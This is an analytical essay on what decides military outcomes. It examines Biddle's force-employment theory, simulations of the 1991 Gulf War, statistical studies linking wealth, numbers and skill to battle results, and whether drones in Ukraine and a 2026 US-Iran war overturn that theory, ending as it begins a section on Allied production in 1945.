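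American skill mattered too. In another run, Biddle kept both Iraqi mistakes and all the American technology but spread the regiment out in a straggling column, as a badly trained unit might after a long march. The regiment lost more than 25 vehicles. Arriving in small groups one after another, it could not destroy enough Iraqi tanks at long range, and the surviving tanks hit the Americans as they came closer.

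These results strongly support the claim that weapons and tactics depend on each other, but they do not support ranking tactics above weapons. Correcting the two Iraqi mistakes raised American losses by 46 vehicles. Removing the thermal sights and command of the air, while leaving the mistakes in place, raised them by 38. As with the three historians who each claimed half the credit for a victory, one person could attribute the low losses almost entirely to Iraqi mistakes and another could attribute them mostly to American technology.

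The simulation also makes the improved Iraqis unrealistically good. In JANUS, every crew performs to American standards unless the researchers add mistakes. Biddle added only two, so removing them left an almost faultless army. He acknowledges that the real Republican Guard would have needed sweeping reforms to fight this well, not just better-dug positions and alert sentries.

The result also depends on the design of those holes. When the Army ran its own version, it assumed that dug-in tanks always had their turrets above ground, and its results were much closer to those Biddle obtained when he corrected only one mistake. The jump to 48 therefore requires tanks that can hide completely. JANUS came close to the real result, with two American vehicles lost instead of one, but matching one real battle is weak evidence that its predictions for hypothetical battles are accurate.

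### The 2005 roundtable

In June 2005 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published a roundtable on Biddle's book. Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, called the book a major contribution and observed that political scientists often use power as a central concept but make little effort to understand its sources. Eliot Cohen, who had directed the US Air Force's large study of the 1991 air war, argued that the theory was circular, that the cases were unrepresentative, and that Biddle neglected air power and measured technology badly. Biddle replied in the same issue, but his article and book had already dealt with much of this criticism.

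Biddle defends the cases by saying he chose them because they were hard for his theory. Such cases are good for refuting the claim that technology or numbers always decide the outcome. But three campaigns chosen for their difficulty do not represent a century of warfare, so they are poor evidence of how often force employment decides it. Biddle also used statistics from many more battles, which bear more directly on how common the pattern is.

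Cohen's complaint about air power is stronger when the question is who wins wars. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for eleven weeks, until the Serbian government agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. Malkasian notes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that Kosovar forces were also fighting on the ground, but that this did not weaken the American belief that air power could largely achieve US goals.

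Biddle's book uses Kosovo as evidence that modern weapons are much less effective against hidden troops than against exposed ones. That may well be true of the Serbian army, but the Serbian government gave in while its army could still fight. This is coercion, which means making an enemy give in by threatening or continuing to harm it. Biddle's theory is about ground, casualties and time, so it does not explain why the government gave in.

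Biddle gives air power more credit on the battlefield than the complaint suggests. He argues that its indirect effects in 1991, such as keeping Iraqi crews out of their tanks, may have mattered as much as the destruction it caused. The simulation supports him. When the Americans had no thermal sights and the Iraqis made both mistakes, the Americans lost 16 vehicles with command of the air and 40 without it.

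Cohen had good reason to object to measuring technology by the age of weapons. In 1991 the Army lent the Marines a few M60A3 tanks, which had better night-vision equipment than the M60A1s. A measure based on the age of the basic tank would miss much of that difference. This kind of error usually makes a factor look less important than it is, so the measure could partly explain a weak statistical link between technology and victory. Biddle acknowledges that his data are imperfect but replies that several datasets point broadly the same way, which helps only if they do not share the same fault. The 73 Easting experiments avoid the problem by adding or removing particular pieces of equipment.

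The title of Horowitz and Rosen's essay refers to another dispute. After 1991 many American analysts believed that a revolution in military affairs had begun, meaning a change in technology, doctrine and organisation that makes older ways of fighting uncompetitive. They expected precision strikes and control of information to replace armoured breakthroughs. Biddle answered that the 1991 war had shown only a new ability to punish mistakes, which matters little between equally skilled armies.

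Even so, his own simulation could support a version of the revolution thesis. The simulated Iraqis still lost disastrously when either of their two mistakes was corrected alone, so a fairly good army may do little better than a bad one against the best-equipped attackers. If few armies can fight almost without error, new weapons have made most of the world's armies uncompetitive, even though the principles of good tactics remain the same.

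Lawrence Freedman asked in the title of his contribution whether Biddle had "a theory of battle or a theory of war". The Gulf War case clearly suggests a theory of battle, because Biddle calls the war's political outcome disappointing and sets it aside to explain the military result.

### How to measure skill before the battle

Cohen's most serious charge is circularity. If an analyst decides that an army had not mastered the modern system because it lost badly, then no defeat can count against the theory. This mistake would be easy to make with the 2008 war in Georgia, because Biddle's model gets the result right only with 95% of the defenders exposed. An analyst who chose that figure because the Georgians lost would be assuming what the theory was supposed to explain.

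Biddle's cases avoid this crude form of circularity. The depth of the British defences in March 1918 was set before the Germans attacked. The Iraqi sand mounds were also built before the attack, and investigators could examine them without knowing who had won. The simulation avoids the problem completely, because the researchers choose the tactics before the computer calculates the losses.

But Biddle knew the results when he decided which facts mattered most. On a map, Iraq's defence in 1991 had much of what his theory recommends, with infantry in front, mechanised divisions behind them and elite reserves in the rear. An analyst who gave most weight to depth and reserves could have rated it quite highly, while one who looked at the sand mounds and the poor observation posts would have rated it very low. The theory needs a rule for weighing these features against each other, and analysts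 would have to set it before they know the outcome.

The Dupuy Institute notes that combat modelers often leave out force employment because they believe nobody can measure its effects. Biddle complained in 1996 that scholars had never studied the skills of national armies systematically. The standard datasets of past battles do not record force employment directly, so he had to use indirect signs of it in his statistical analysis.

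A measure that avoided the circularity would rely on things observers can count before a battle. Aerial photographs can show what share of vehicles is dug in or hidden, how far apart units are, how many defensive lines there are and how much of the force is in reserve. Exercises can show how long artillery takes to answer a call for fire, whether warnings from observation posts reach the main force, and whether lieutenants change a plan without asking permission. For past wars, coders could take the same information from records that stop on the eve of the battle, with the armies' names removed so that the coders could not guess the result.

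The researchers would then publish the scores and predict ground gained, losses and duration for battles they had not used to set the weights. The theory would be in doubt if armies with low scores regularly beat armies with high scores when neither side had much better weapons or many more troops, or if the scores did not improve predictions based on weapons and troop numbers alone.

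## What battle statistics show about skill, wealth and numbers

Biddle wrote in *Military Power* that the usual measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips at predicting real military outcomes". Researchers have since tested this claim on hundreds of battles and disputes. Their results depend heavily on whether they count victories or casualties.

The most widely used measure, the Composite Indicator of National Capability, combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. Scholars turn two countries' scores into a ratio. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found this ratio barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same underlying data, and it predicted outcomes better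 by an order of magnitude. The new score may still be only modestly better than guessing, but part of the ratio's failure evidently came from its formula rather than the resources it counted.

Evidence on full-scale wars also counts against the coin-flip claim. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compares wealth, democracy and military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states, and finds that relative military capability is the strongest and most consistent.

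### Which disputes become wars

The side with fewer resources has won about half of all modern wars. The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2010 that this is weak evidence about the value of resources, because governments choose whether to fight. A weak government that expects to lose will usually give way. It fights mainly when it has some other advantage, such as caring much more about the outcome.

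In an invented example, one country has far more resources than the other in each of 100 disputes. The weaker country gives in 80 times. In the other 20 disputes it cares enough about the outcome to make the odds even, so it fights, and each side wins 10 wars. A dataset of wars includes only those 20 cases, so it shows no link between resources and victory, even though the stronger country got its way in 90 of the 100 disputes.

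Researchers call this a selection effect. Correcting for it is hard because it requires a good account of which disputes turn into wars. *War Is in the Error Term* treats uncertainty as a necessary condition of war. On that view, scholars may learn to predict crises but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

The problem is smaller in data on battles, because a government already at war cannot choose a new opponent for each battle. But commanders still avoid battles they expect to lose.

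### Winning a battle and its price

In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973, treating success much as economists treat a factory's output, with troops, leadership, morale and surprise among the inputs. Superior numbers remained crucial throughout the period, and leadership, morale and surprise continued to matter as weapons improved. If numbers help to win battles, the coin-flip claim cannot hold for every outcome.

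Grauer and Horowitz (2012) tested Biddle's theory directly in *What Determines Military Victory?* They chose battles that had proved decisive and coded each one as a victory or a defeat. The political scientists Cochran and Long object to both decisions. Researchers who choose battles knowing how the war ended leave out the long run of indecisive fighting that came before, so even a strong link between modern-system tactics and victory in decisive battles might not hold for ordinary ones. Coding only victory or defeat hides the victor's losses. In 1979 China won a campaign in northern Vietnam but suffered such heavy losses that it decided against going on to Hanoi.

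Cochran and Long prefer the loss-exchange ratio, which is enemy losses divided by one's own. (They and many other researchers invert it, so in their work a lower figure is better.) The side with the better ratio is often not the official winner of the war.

| War | Side | Result | Enemy losses for each of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | United States | Won | more than 33 |
| Winter War with Finland, 1939–40 | Soviet Union | Won | less than 0.2 |
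| War of Attrition with Egypt, 1969–70 | Israel | Draw | about 14 |
| Second Kashmir War, 1965 | India | Lost | 1.2 |
| War with Chad, 1986–87 | Libya | Lost | 0.14 |

Cochran and Long collected casualty figures for nearly 1,000 battles between 1816 and 1990 to calculate loss-exchange ratios for wars with more than two participants. They used the data to re-examine the well-known finding that democracies won 80% of their wars between 1816 and 1988 and autocracies only 43%. Some scholars had explained this partly by saying that democracies fight better. Among countries that had been attacked, democracies were significantly more likely to win, but their loss-exchange ratios were not significantly better. Countries with more military resources and better troops did have better ratios.

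The loss-exchange ratio leaves something out too, since an army can have an excellent ratio while losing the ground it was supposed to hold.

### Beckley's test of economic development

Beckley used loss-exchange ratios to study why some armies fight better, soldier for soldier, than others. His main data were 381 twentieth-century battles from a collection that Trevor Dupuy's organisation had compiled for the US Army. Biddle and Stephen Long had corrected the collection and analysed it in 2004. They found that education, culture, democracy and relations between soldiers and politicians all affected the ratio, after accounting for each side's share of the troops and how many tanks, guns and ground-attack aircraft were present.

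Beckley reran the same model with one added variable, the attacker's share of the two sides' combined income per person in the year before the battle. If the attacker's income per person was $6,000 and the defender's was $2,000, the attacker's share was 0.75.

The richer side fought better, and the result was significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a pattern less than once in a hundred times. A real relationship is therefore likely, but the significance level does not show how large the effect is. Once the model included income, education no longer had a significant effect, and neither did the two cultural differences that had suggested a Western advantage, one of them between Israel and its Muslim opponents. Democracy was associated with worse ratios, as it had been in Biddle and Long's model, and so were recent coups.

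Beckley's result held when he removed the most extreme cases, kept only one battle per month for each pair of opponents, and tried a separate dataset of two-country wars. But when he measured development by energy use or by iron and steel output per person, it was significant only in models that left out culture. When he included culture, two of the cultural differences became significant again. He therefore has stronger evidence that wealth matters than that culture does not.

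The battles are also an unrepresentative sample. Cochran and Long point out that they come from only 18 of the twentieth century's 46 wars between states, and 85% involve the United States, Israel or Germany. Almost all of the Vietnam War is missing. Some of the apparent effect of wealth could come from other things that made those three countries good at fighting. Beckley tried to allow for lasting differences between each pair of opponents, but this required 64 variables, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred battles.

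### Why the ratio cannot show what numbers are worth

Biddle found that several measures of material strength failed to predict casualty ratios. Beckley replied that this was an unfair test because these ratios measure the quality of an army's units, whereas the size of an army or an economy measures quantity. He quotes a Finnish saying that each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, but an army with that advantage could still lose if it were outnumbered by more than ten to one.

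Suppose an army of 100,000 fights one of 600,000 and kills five enemy soldiers for each of its own that dies. When the small army has lost its last soldier, the large one has lost 500,000 and still has 100,000 left. The large army wins because of its numbers, even though it kills only 0.2 enemy soldiers for each of its own that dies. The effect of numbers would not show up in a study of this ratio alone.

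Beckley's argument is largely right but goes slightly too far. Where many soldiers can fire at a few, greater numbers should also improve the casualty ratio, so a failure to find this effect is still weak evidence against the value of numbers. Biddle found mixed results when he looked at ground gained instead of casualties. The number of defenders in a given space did affect how far attackers advanced, as we would expect if numbers matter.

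Only measures of material strength per person or per soldier make sense for explaining a ratio, so Beckley also tested military spending per soldier. Higher spending improved the ratio when income per person was the only other factor in the model. Once he included all the other factors, spending was no longer statistically significant, but income still was. He gives Fascist Italy as an example of high spending without development. In the mid-1930s it spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but it had only 2.8% of the world's manufacturing in 1938 and entered the Second World War with obsolete tanks and aircraft.

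### Is wealth a rival to skill or a source of it?

Beckley presents economic development as the main cause of military effectiveness, and he thinks it works by improving equipment and skill. He cites Biddle on why soldiers need demanding tactics to survive modern firepower. In his account, wealth is partly a cause of good force employment, so his argument is not a rejection of Biddle's.

Wealth can improve an army's skill by paying for practice. Soviet T-62 tank engines reportedly wore out within 500 hours of use. The Soviet army therefore kept much of its equipment in storage and brought it out for exercises only once or twice a year. A crew that rarely drives its tank cannot learn to move from cover to cover while another unit fires. Rich countries can also pay experienced soldiers enough to keep them, and have more trained managers to organise supply.

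Wealth cannot be the whole explanation, because armies can change faster than economies. Britain's shallow defences gave way in March 1918, but later that year its army attacked successfully with modern-system methods, and income per person hardly explains this change. Beckley also accepts that a few poor countries, such as North Vietnam, have run military operations well, though he regards them as exceptions.

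Data on both income and tactics could separate these possibilities. If the effect of income disappeared among armies that used the same tactics, wealth would matter mainly because it helps armies learn those tactics. If rich armies still did better, equipment, medical care or supply would have to explain their remaining advantage. Beckley's data don't include tactics, so his result is compatible with either explanation.

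### Money and the same two opponents

A correlation between wealth and victory can also mislead because bad government may weaken both the economy and the army. Federle, Rohner and Schularick (2025), in *Who Wins Wars?*, avoided this problem by using changes in world commodity prices, which most countries cannot control. When the price of oil rises, an oil exporter receives a windfall and its opponent may not. They studied 742 disputes between pairs of countries from 1977 to 2013, and used each country's exports and imports before the dispute to calculate its windfall.

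Their most demanding comparison is between different disputes involving the same pair of countries, which largely removes the effect of lasting differences in military skill. A windfall worth 10% of a country's GDP, relative to its opponent, raised its chance of winning rather than drawing by 3.2 percentage points. During conflicts, only about a tenth of a windfall reached the military. If money helps only through military spending, extra spending of 10% of GDP would raise the chance by about 32 points. That figure is an extrapolation, since countries in conflict spent an average of only about 5% of GDP on their armed forces.

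Libya's wars with Chad fit the pattern. Libya won the first while oil prices were surging and lost the second after they collapsed, when it could no longer pay cash for Soviet weapons. But only 1.4% of the disputes in the study were full-scale wars, and more than a third involved only a display of force. The study is good evidence that money helps governments get their way in confrontations, but much weaker evidence about long wars.

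### Skill and large technological gaps in the data

None of these datasets measures skill well. Biddle and Long, like Grauer and Horowitz, used recent coups as a sign of bad relations between soldiers and politicians. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* objects that a country may have no coups either because its officers accept civilian rule or because its ruler has left the army too weak to organise one. A ruler who weakens the army in this way may well ruin its ability to fight, yet the coup measure would rate it as highly as an army whose officers accept civilian rule. Ratings of leadership or morale made after the battle are open to the charge of circularity that Cohen made against Biddle's theory.

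An army that coordinates poorly can still win, as Russia did in its five-day war with Georgia in 2008. Biddle's model wrongly predicted that the Georgians would contain the attack. According to *Blitzkrieg reconsidered*, Georgia had a small advantage in technology on Biddle's measure, scoring 9.59 against Russia's 8.18, while Russia had the advantage in numbers. Russian forces worked together badly. Troops fired a missile at a Russian fighter because nobody had told them that Russian aircraft had joined the war, and unofficial analyses attribute only 48 of 67 Russian deaths to enemy fire. The model predicts least reliably when both armies lack the modern system and neither has an overwhelming advantage in numbers or weapons.

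The datasets also contain few battles in which one side had vastly better weapons. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern rifles killed about 11,000 opponents and lost 49 soldiers. In most of the battles Beckley analysed, the armies' weapons were much closer in quality. Statistics from those battles can suggest how much a better generation of tanks helps, but they cannot show whether skill or numbers would still matter if the gap were at least as wide as at Omdurman.

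## Whether drones in Ukraine have overturned the theory

Biddle accepted in 2004 that a technology able to find and destroy any target, however well hidden, would overturn the modern system. Small drones now watch the front in Ukraine almost continuously and can chase a single soldier. The war is therefore the best current test of whether dispersion and cover still work.

In a 2023 article for Military Times, Biddle argued that the war was more evolutionary than revolutionary. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their initial tanks in a year and a half. But Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943 alone, which was possible because its factories kept building more. The British lost 98% of their tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, and few people concluded that the tank was obsolete.

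Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery. If it caused 85% of Russian casualties, as some observers believed, then Ukrainian guns, using drones to find targets, had inflicted about eight casualties per 100 rounds. The figure was about two in the First World War and three in the Second. Biddle saw this as a steady rise over a century, and thought it had stayed steady because armies adapted. In Ukraine, Russia jammed the GPS signals that guided American-supplied HIMARS rockets, and both armies spread out, dug in and hid.

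The pattern of advances also fitted his theory. Russia overran large areas in the first weeks of its 2022 invasion. Ukraine broke through a thinly held front near Kharkiv that September, but its 2023 offensive stalled against deep, prepared defences.

However, a low rate of tank losses is weaker evidence than it seems that drones are not very dangerous, because an army will also lose few tanks if the threat from drones keeps it from using them. Biddle's comparison was reasonable for 2023, when both armies were still attacking with tanks. By September 2026, Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults, according to a Ukrainian military spokesman cited in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026).

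### What the casualty figures show

Biddle was writing when artillery was still the main killer. Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers in 2022 and at least 500 in 2026, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*. Most of their drones are first-person-view drones, small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera.

Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, reports in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that Ukraine made about 4 million drones in 2025, and that drone units make up 20% of its forces and cause more than 80% of enemy casualties. On those figures, the average soldier in a drone unit causes 16 times as many casualties as the average soldier elsewhere. But drone crews rely on those other soldiers. Infantry hold the positions that Russian soldiers have to leave cover to attack, and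 other troops bring up the drones and batteries, so an army of only drone crews would not be 16 times as deadly.

The newest official figures give a somewhat lower share. Ukraine's Defence Ministry reported on 27 October 2026 that drones had killed or seriously wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. In September they accounted for 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, or 71%. An official claim in June had put the share above 90%, as RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) reported. All these numbers come from a government at war. Ukrainian units also earn points for hits verified on video and can exchange those points for more equipment, so they have good reason to record every drone strike. Shells leave no such recording, which may inflate the drones' share.

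Many hits also depend on both drones and other weapons. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, reports that drones supply 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, so many successful artillery strikes depend on them. Drones rely on other weapons too. Mandle's *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (2026) cites reports that most first-person-view drones hit armoured vehicles that mines or anti-tank missiles had already stopped. Mandle's evidence goes up to about the end of 2024, and drones' contribution to hits has probably grown since.

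A rough calculation extends Biddle's artillery comparison to 2026. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to a mid-2026 essay from the Hoover Institution. The ministry's total works out at about 1,000 casualties a day, or 11 per 100 drones, compared with Biddle's figure of eight per 100 artillery rounds. The rate for drones is probably too low, because some drones attack oil refineries, vehicles or other drones, and the ministry does not count lightly wounded soldiers. Even so, it does not suggest a sudden jump in casualties per shot. The larger changes are in price, range and the ability to hit moving targets.

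Buying more drones has not produced a matching rise in casualties either. According to h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026), drones caused between 26,000 and 34,000 Russian casualties in every month from January to September, with no clear upward trend, although Ukraine's procurement agency contracted for four times as many drones as in the previous year. Some of those drones may not have reached the front yet, but the flat trend could also mean that Russian soldiers were getting better at avoiding drones or that fewer of them were in the open.

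### Why crossing the kill zone is so dangerous

The kill zone is the belt of land on either side of the front where drones can quickly find and hit whatever moves. Its depth is 20 kilometres according to the spokesman quoted by Rushton, and 20 to 50 kilometres according to the Hoover Institution essay.

An attack on a vehicle in Ukraine usually begins with a surveillance drone. Its crew sees the vehicle leave a wood and marks the position on Delta, a Ukrainian digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites, sound sensors and soldiers. Another crew then sends a first-person-view drone to attack the vehicle. Zagorodnyuk writes that the time from detection to attack has shrunk to minutes, and sometimes seconds. If the vehicle turns or speeds up, the pilot can follow it. A tank can usually escape artillery fire by driving away, but moving makes it easier to spot from a drone.

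Drones also weaken suppression. Shelling a trench keeps its machine-gunners from aiming, but it does nothing to a drone pilot in a cellar several kilometres behind them. The attacker has to find the pilots, cut their radio links or shoot down their drones before moving. Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, argues more generally that manoeuvre still matters but increasingly depends on first wearing down the enemy's sensors, weapons and communications.

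A small risk per kilometre becomes prohibitive when the zone is deep. Suppose a vehicle has a 3% chance of being destroyed by a drone on each kilometre of its journey. Of 100 vehicles, 97 would survive one kilometre, 54 would survive 20 and only 22 would survive 50. Supply trucks face these odds on every trip. If camouflage and jamming halved the risk to 1.5% per kilometre, 74 vehicles would survive 20 kilometres and 47 would survive 50, more than double the number at the higher risk. Skill at staying hidden therefore becomes more valuable as the zone gets deeper, as Biddle's theory would predict.

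But an army also has to concentrate to attack, and concentration is hard to hide. Hundreds of armoured vehicles gathering behind one sector would come under attack before they reached the front. Ukraine also has drones that strike depots, command posts and reserves 30 to 300 kilometres away. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) argues that cheap drones challenge the principle of concentrating forces.

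The defender's reserves have to move under drones too, so drones have slowed both sides in Biddle's race between concentration and response. The defender still gains more because his forward troops can stay in cover. The Hoover Institution essay describes fewer than 200 soldiers in a typical square kilometre at the front, with only 10 to 30 infantry on the line. A front that thin would once have been vulnerable to a breakthrough, but it can hold now because the attacker cannot easily mass troops in front of it.

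Wounded soldiers also have to cross the zone to reach a hospital. Commanders quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* say that up to 70% of Russian casualties are now deaths. In most modern wars the wounded have far outnumbered the dead. If the commanders are even roughly right, this is a sharper break with the past than any change in hits per shot.

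### How the armies have adapted

Russia has largely given up attacking in large formations. It now sends groups of a few soldiers, who use concealment to slip between Ukrainian positions. These groups are harder to find than a column of tanks, but they can take and hold much less ground.

Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In 2023 most Ukrainian first-person-view drones used two frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, according to Molloy, the drones' frequencies ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and there were not enough jammers along the front to cover them all. Newer drones switch frequency automatically, and some can steer themselves over the last part of the flight. Others trail a thin optical fibre that carries the signal back to the pilot, leaving no radio link to jam. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break.

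Ukrainian troops have also hung nets over supply roads to protect against drones, and crews have fitted their vehicles with steel mesh. Interceptor drones attack other drones, and the Hoover Institution essay compares them with the fighter aircraft that followed the first reconnaissance planes in the First World War. Ground robots carry supplies through the kill zone and increasingly fight there. A typical Ukrainian robot costs about $24,000, and according to the manufacturers' association, a brigade could buy 77 for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle. Drones can still destroy the robots, but the army then loses money and factory output instead of a crew.

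None of these measures gives a lasting advantage, because each side copies the other. Steve Feldstein said in a Carnegie Endowment (2026) discussion that the Russians fell behind, then did much the same things with drones as the Ukrainians. The two sides came to compete in manufacturing as much as in tactics.

Ukraine's account of its 2026 offensives suggests that an army can still get through a defence in depth. On 27 October President Volodymyr Zelenskyy described three offensives from that year, as reported in UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground*. He said that one had retaken more than 800 square kilometres, and that another had broken through the second and third Russian defensive lines and retaken more than 200. In the third, he said, soldiers had travelled more than 15 kilometres through tunnels and come out behind the Russian front. These claims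 should be treated with caution because UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government outlet. The gains were also small, since 800 square kilometres is a square about 28 kilometres on each side.

Most weeks bring much smaller changes. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) measured a net Russian loss of about 7 square kilometres in the Donbas in the last week of November, and a gain of 14 near Kharkiv. According to the newsletter, Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had very likely run out of strength.

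### The argument for continuity

On one reading, drones have made exposure more dangerous without changing how soldiers survive it. Soldiers still rely on cover, concealment and dispersion, as they did in 1918, but they now need more of all three, and much further from the front.

Combined arms still matter. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's recent improvement partly to better use of drones, but much more to integrating them with infantry and artillery. A Ukrainian colonel told the US Army War College's War Room (2026) that drones cannot replace rockets and artillery, because of weather, reaction time and their limited destructive effect. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, cites reports from the front that artillery bombardments make drones more effective by disrupting jammers and forcing infantry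 to take shelter.

Drones may also look dominant because the armies facing them have manoeuvred badly. Salinas and LeVay (2026) raise this possibility in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, borrowing the historian Jeremy Black's remark that the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry. Wirtz thinks that a fully equipped combined-arms force, with good jamming and its own interceptors, might get through before enemy drones had much effect. Nobody has tried this in war against an opponent with drones on the Ukrainian scale, so it is still conjecture.

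People have often been too quick to declare inventions revolutionary. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* notes that Biddle listed six examples, including dynamite, the naval torpedo and the aeroplane. The list is a good reason to be cautious about such claims, but it cannot show that the claim about drones is wrong.

### The argument for a revolution in military affairs

Zagorodnyuk argues that drones have made two central assumptions of Western doctrine unreliable. One is that a well-trained army can mass its forces and manoeuvre. The other is that air superiority, meaning enough control of the air to operate without serious interference, will protect troops on the ground. An air force may drive away every enemy aircraft at high altitude and still leave thousands of drones flying a hundred metres above the ground.

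An army that keeps to the old doctrine would then become uncompetitive, as a revolution in military affairs implies. Recent exercises offer some support. Dougherty (2026), in *Achieving Breakthrough*, reports that experienced Ukrainian drone units quickly defeated front-line NATO armoured units, which are better trained than the Russian troops whose failures might otherwise explain the drones' success. But defeat in an exercise does not reliably predict defeat in war. The American tank units that beat the Republican Guard in 1991 had almost always lost their mock battles beforehand. The NATO units may have lost because they were meeting these tactics for the first time.

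Dougherty compares the present with 1914, when firepower stopped movement. He warns against relying on massed drone strikes to clear a path for tanks, because the huge bombardments of the First World War made the situation worse. He proposes building new machines that fly just above the ground and fight there as manoeuvre units, a change he likens to the one from horses to tanks. Biddle draws a different lesson from the same war, in which new tactics restored movement before the tank had matured. If that precedent holds, armies may learn to cross the kill zone by better combining equipment they already have.

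Zagorodnyuk attributes the effect of Ukrainian drones, many of which are deliberately simple, to large numbers, shared information and constant modification. He does not claim that any single type of drone caused the revolution. Units have their own workshops, and manufacturers change designs within weeks or days in response to reports from the front. In a speech to a conference on US-Ukrainian security, Melcher (2026) said that the revolution lay in this cycle of innovation, and that drones in themselves were no more revolutionary than anti-tank guided missiles had been.

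The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. The combination of tactics that armies developed in 1917 and 1918 also made older ways of fighting uncompetitive, so it could count as a revolution in military affairs too. A second revolution could replace parts of the modern system and still leave force employment as important as Biddle says. It would not make drones a decisive technology, since Russia also has millions of them and has not won.

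Mandle goes further and denies that drones have affected strategic outcomes at all. He thought Russia's larger army could outlast Ukraine's, and noted predictions that both sides would have to discuss peace in 2025. The war was still going on in December 2026. Drones have probably helped Ukraine's smaller army hold out, which is an important strategic effect even though it is not victory.

### What the war with Iran adds

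The 2026 war between the United States and Iran tested the claim about air superiority in a case involving a much stronger air force than Russia's or Ukraine's. Iran used many Shaheds, cheap long-range drones that fly into their targets and explode, against American forces and the infrastructure of American allies in the Middle East. According to Zagorodnyuk, the drones exposed the limits of even advanced air defences, and defenders often had to shoot them down with far more expensive missiles. Kinzer, in *Drones are blowing up old assumptions about US foreign policy*, notes that the Americans turned to Ukraine for advice.

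The defence analyst Scharre (2026) called the conflict America's first taste of an era in which cheap drones and AI reduce the advantage of the strongest militaries. That seems right for the defence of bases and cities. An airbase or an oil refinery cannot disperse or hide, so it is almost completely exposed, and Biddle's reasoning also implies that cheap, precise weapons would do great damage there. But attacks on fixed targets provide very little evidence about whether a well-prepared army could cross a drone-covered front.

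### Which results would decide the question

The stalemate in Ukraine cannot show whether drones have overturned the theory, because both readings predict it. Biddle's theory predicts little movement when two armies both hide well and defend in depth, whatever weapons they have. Cases where one side is much better than the other at force employment are more informative.

If drones have only extended the old logic, a skilled attacker should still break through a shallow or badly hidden defence, even when the defender has plenty of drones. Advances should become faster, with fewer losses, as interceptors, jamming and ground robots improve. Ukraine's claimed breakthroughs in 2026 offer some support for this, but judging them would require independent evidence of Ukrainian losses and of how well the Russians had prepared their lines.

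Repeated failure of such attacks, even by well-trained troops with strong artillery, air support and protection against drones, would be evidence of a revolution. A war in which a small army built around drones quickly beat a larger one built around tanks and manned aircraft would also be evidence, provided the larger army had had time to adapt its tactics. If the larger army could recover by adding drones and jammers to its existing brigades, the change would look more like evolution.

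Biddle's theory would be much harder to defend if soldiers could no longer hide, but small groups of infantry still hold the front by staying out of sight. Most drones still need a human pilot, and Zagorodnyuk describes fully autonomous weapons as immature. Cheap machines that could search every wood and cellar without a pilot would come much closer to the technology that Biddle said would overturn the modern system.

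## Production, supply and attrition in the Allied victory of 1945

From 1942 to 1944 the great powers built more than 400,000 combat aircraft and more than 200,000 tanks, most of them in American, Soviet and British factories. These Allies outproduced the Axis powers (Germany, Italy and Japan) and then defeated them, but greater resources had not guaranteed victory earlier in the war. Germany beat France in 1940 with a smaller economy than its opponents had, and the Red Army suffered terrible defeats in 1941 even though it had far more tanks than the Germans.

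### From raw materials to the front

An aircraft factory needs aluminium, which comes from bauxite that someone has to mine and ship to a smelter. While the factory builds the aircraft, a flying school has to train a pilot, which uses fuel. The pilot then flies the aircraft, or a ship carries it, to a base near the front, where mechanics need spare parts to keep it working. Every lost aircraft has to be replaced in the same way.

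Air forces fight with the aircraft they have at the front, which depends on losses as well as output. If the same number of aircraft arrives every month, and the air force loses the same share of its strength every month, its size settles at

strength = monthly arrivals ÷ share lost each month

An air force that receives 1,000 aircraft a month and loses 25% of its strength each month will settle at 4,000 aircraft. If deliveries triple to 3,000 and the loss rate triples to 75%, it will still have 4,000, but it will lose 3,000 aircraft a month, many of them with their pilots.

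Germany built 11,600 combat aircraft in 1942 and 34,100 in 1944, according to *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998). But its losses in 1944 averaged 73% of its fighter strength each month, and about half of them happened outside combat, according to *How the War Was Won*, a review by the Royal Air Force officer Alexander of a book by the historian Phillips O'Brien. *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness during the Second World War?* (2021) attributes the decline to too few aircraft, poorly trained pilots and outdated types, and traces the causes of all three back to 1933.

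### What each side produced

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, sets an upper limit on what a country can spend on war. The table gives Harrison's estimates in billions of dollars at 1990 prices. The last column also includes France, Italy and Austria, and counts the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies throughout, although they entered the war only in 1941.

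| Year | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany | Japan | Allied GDP ÷ Axis GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
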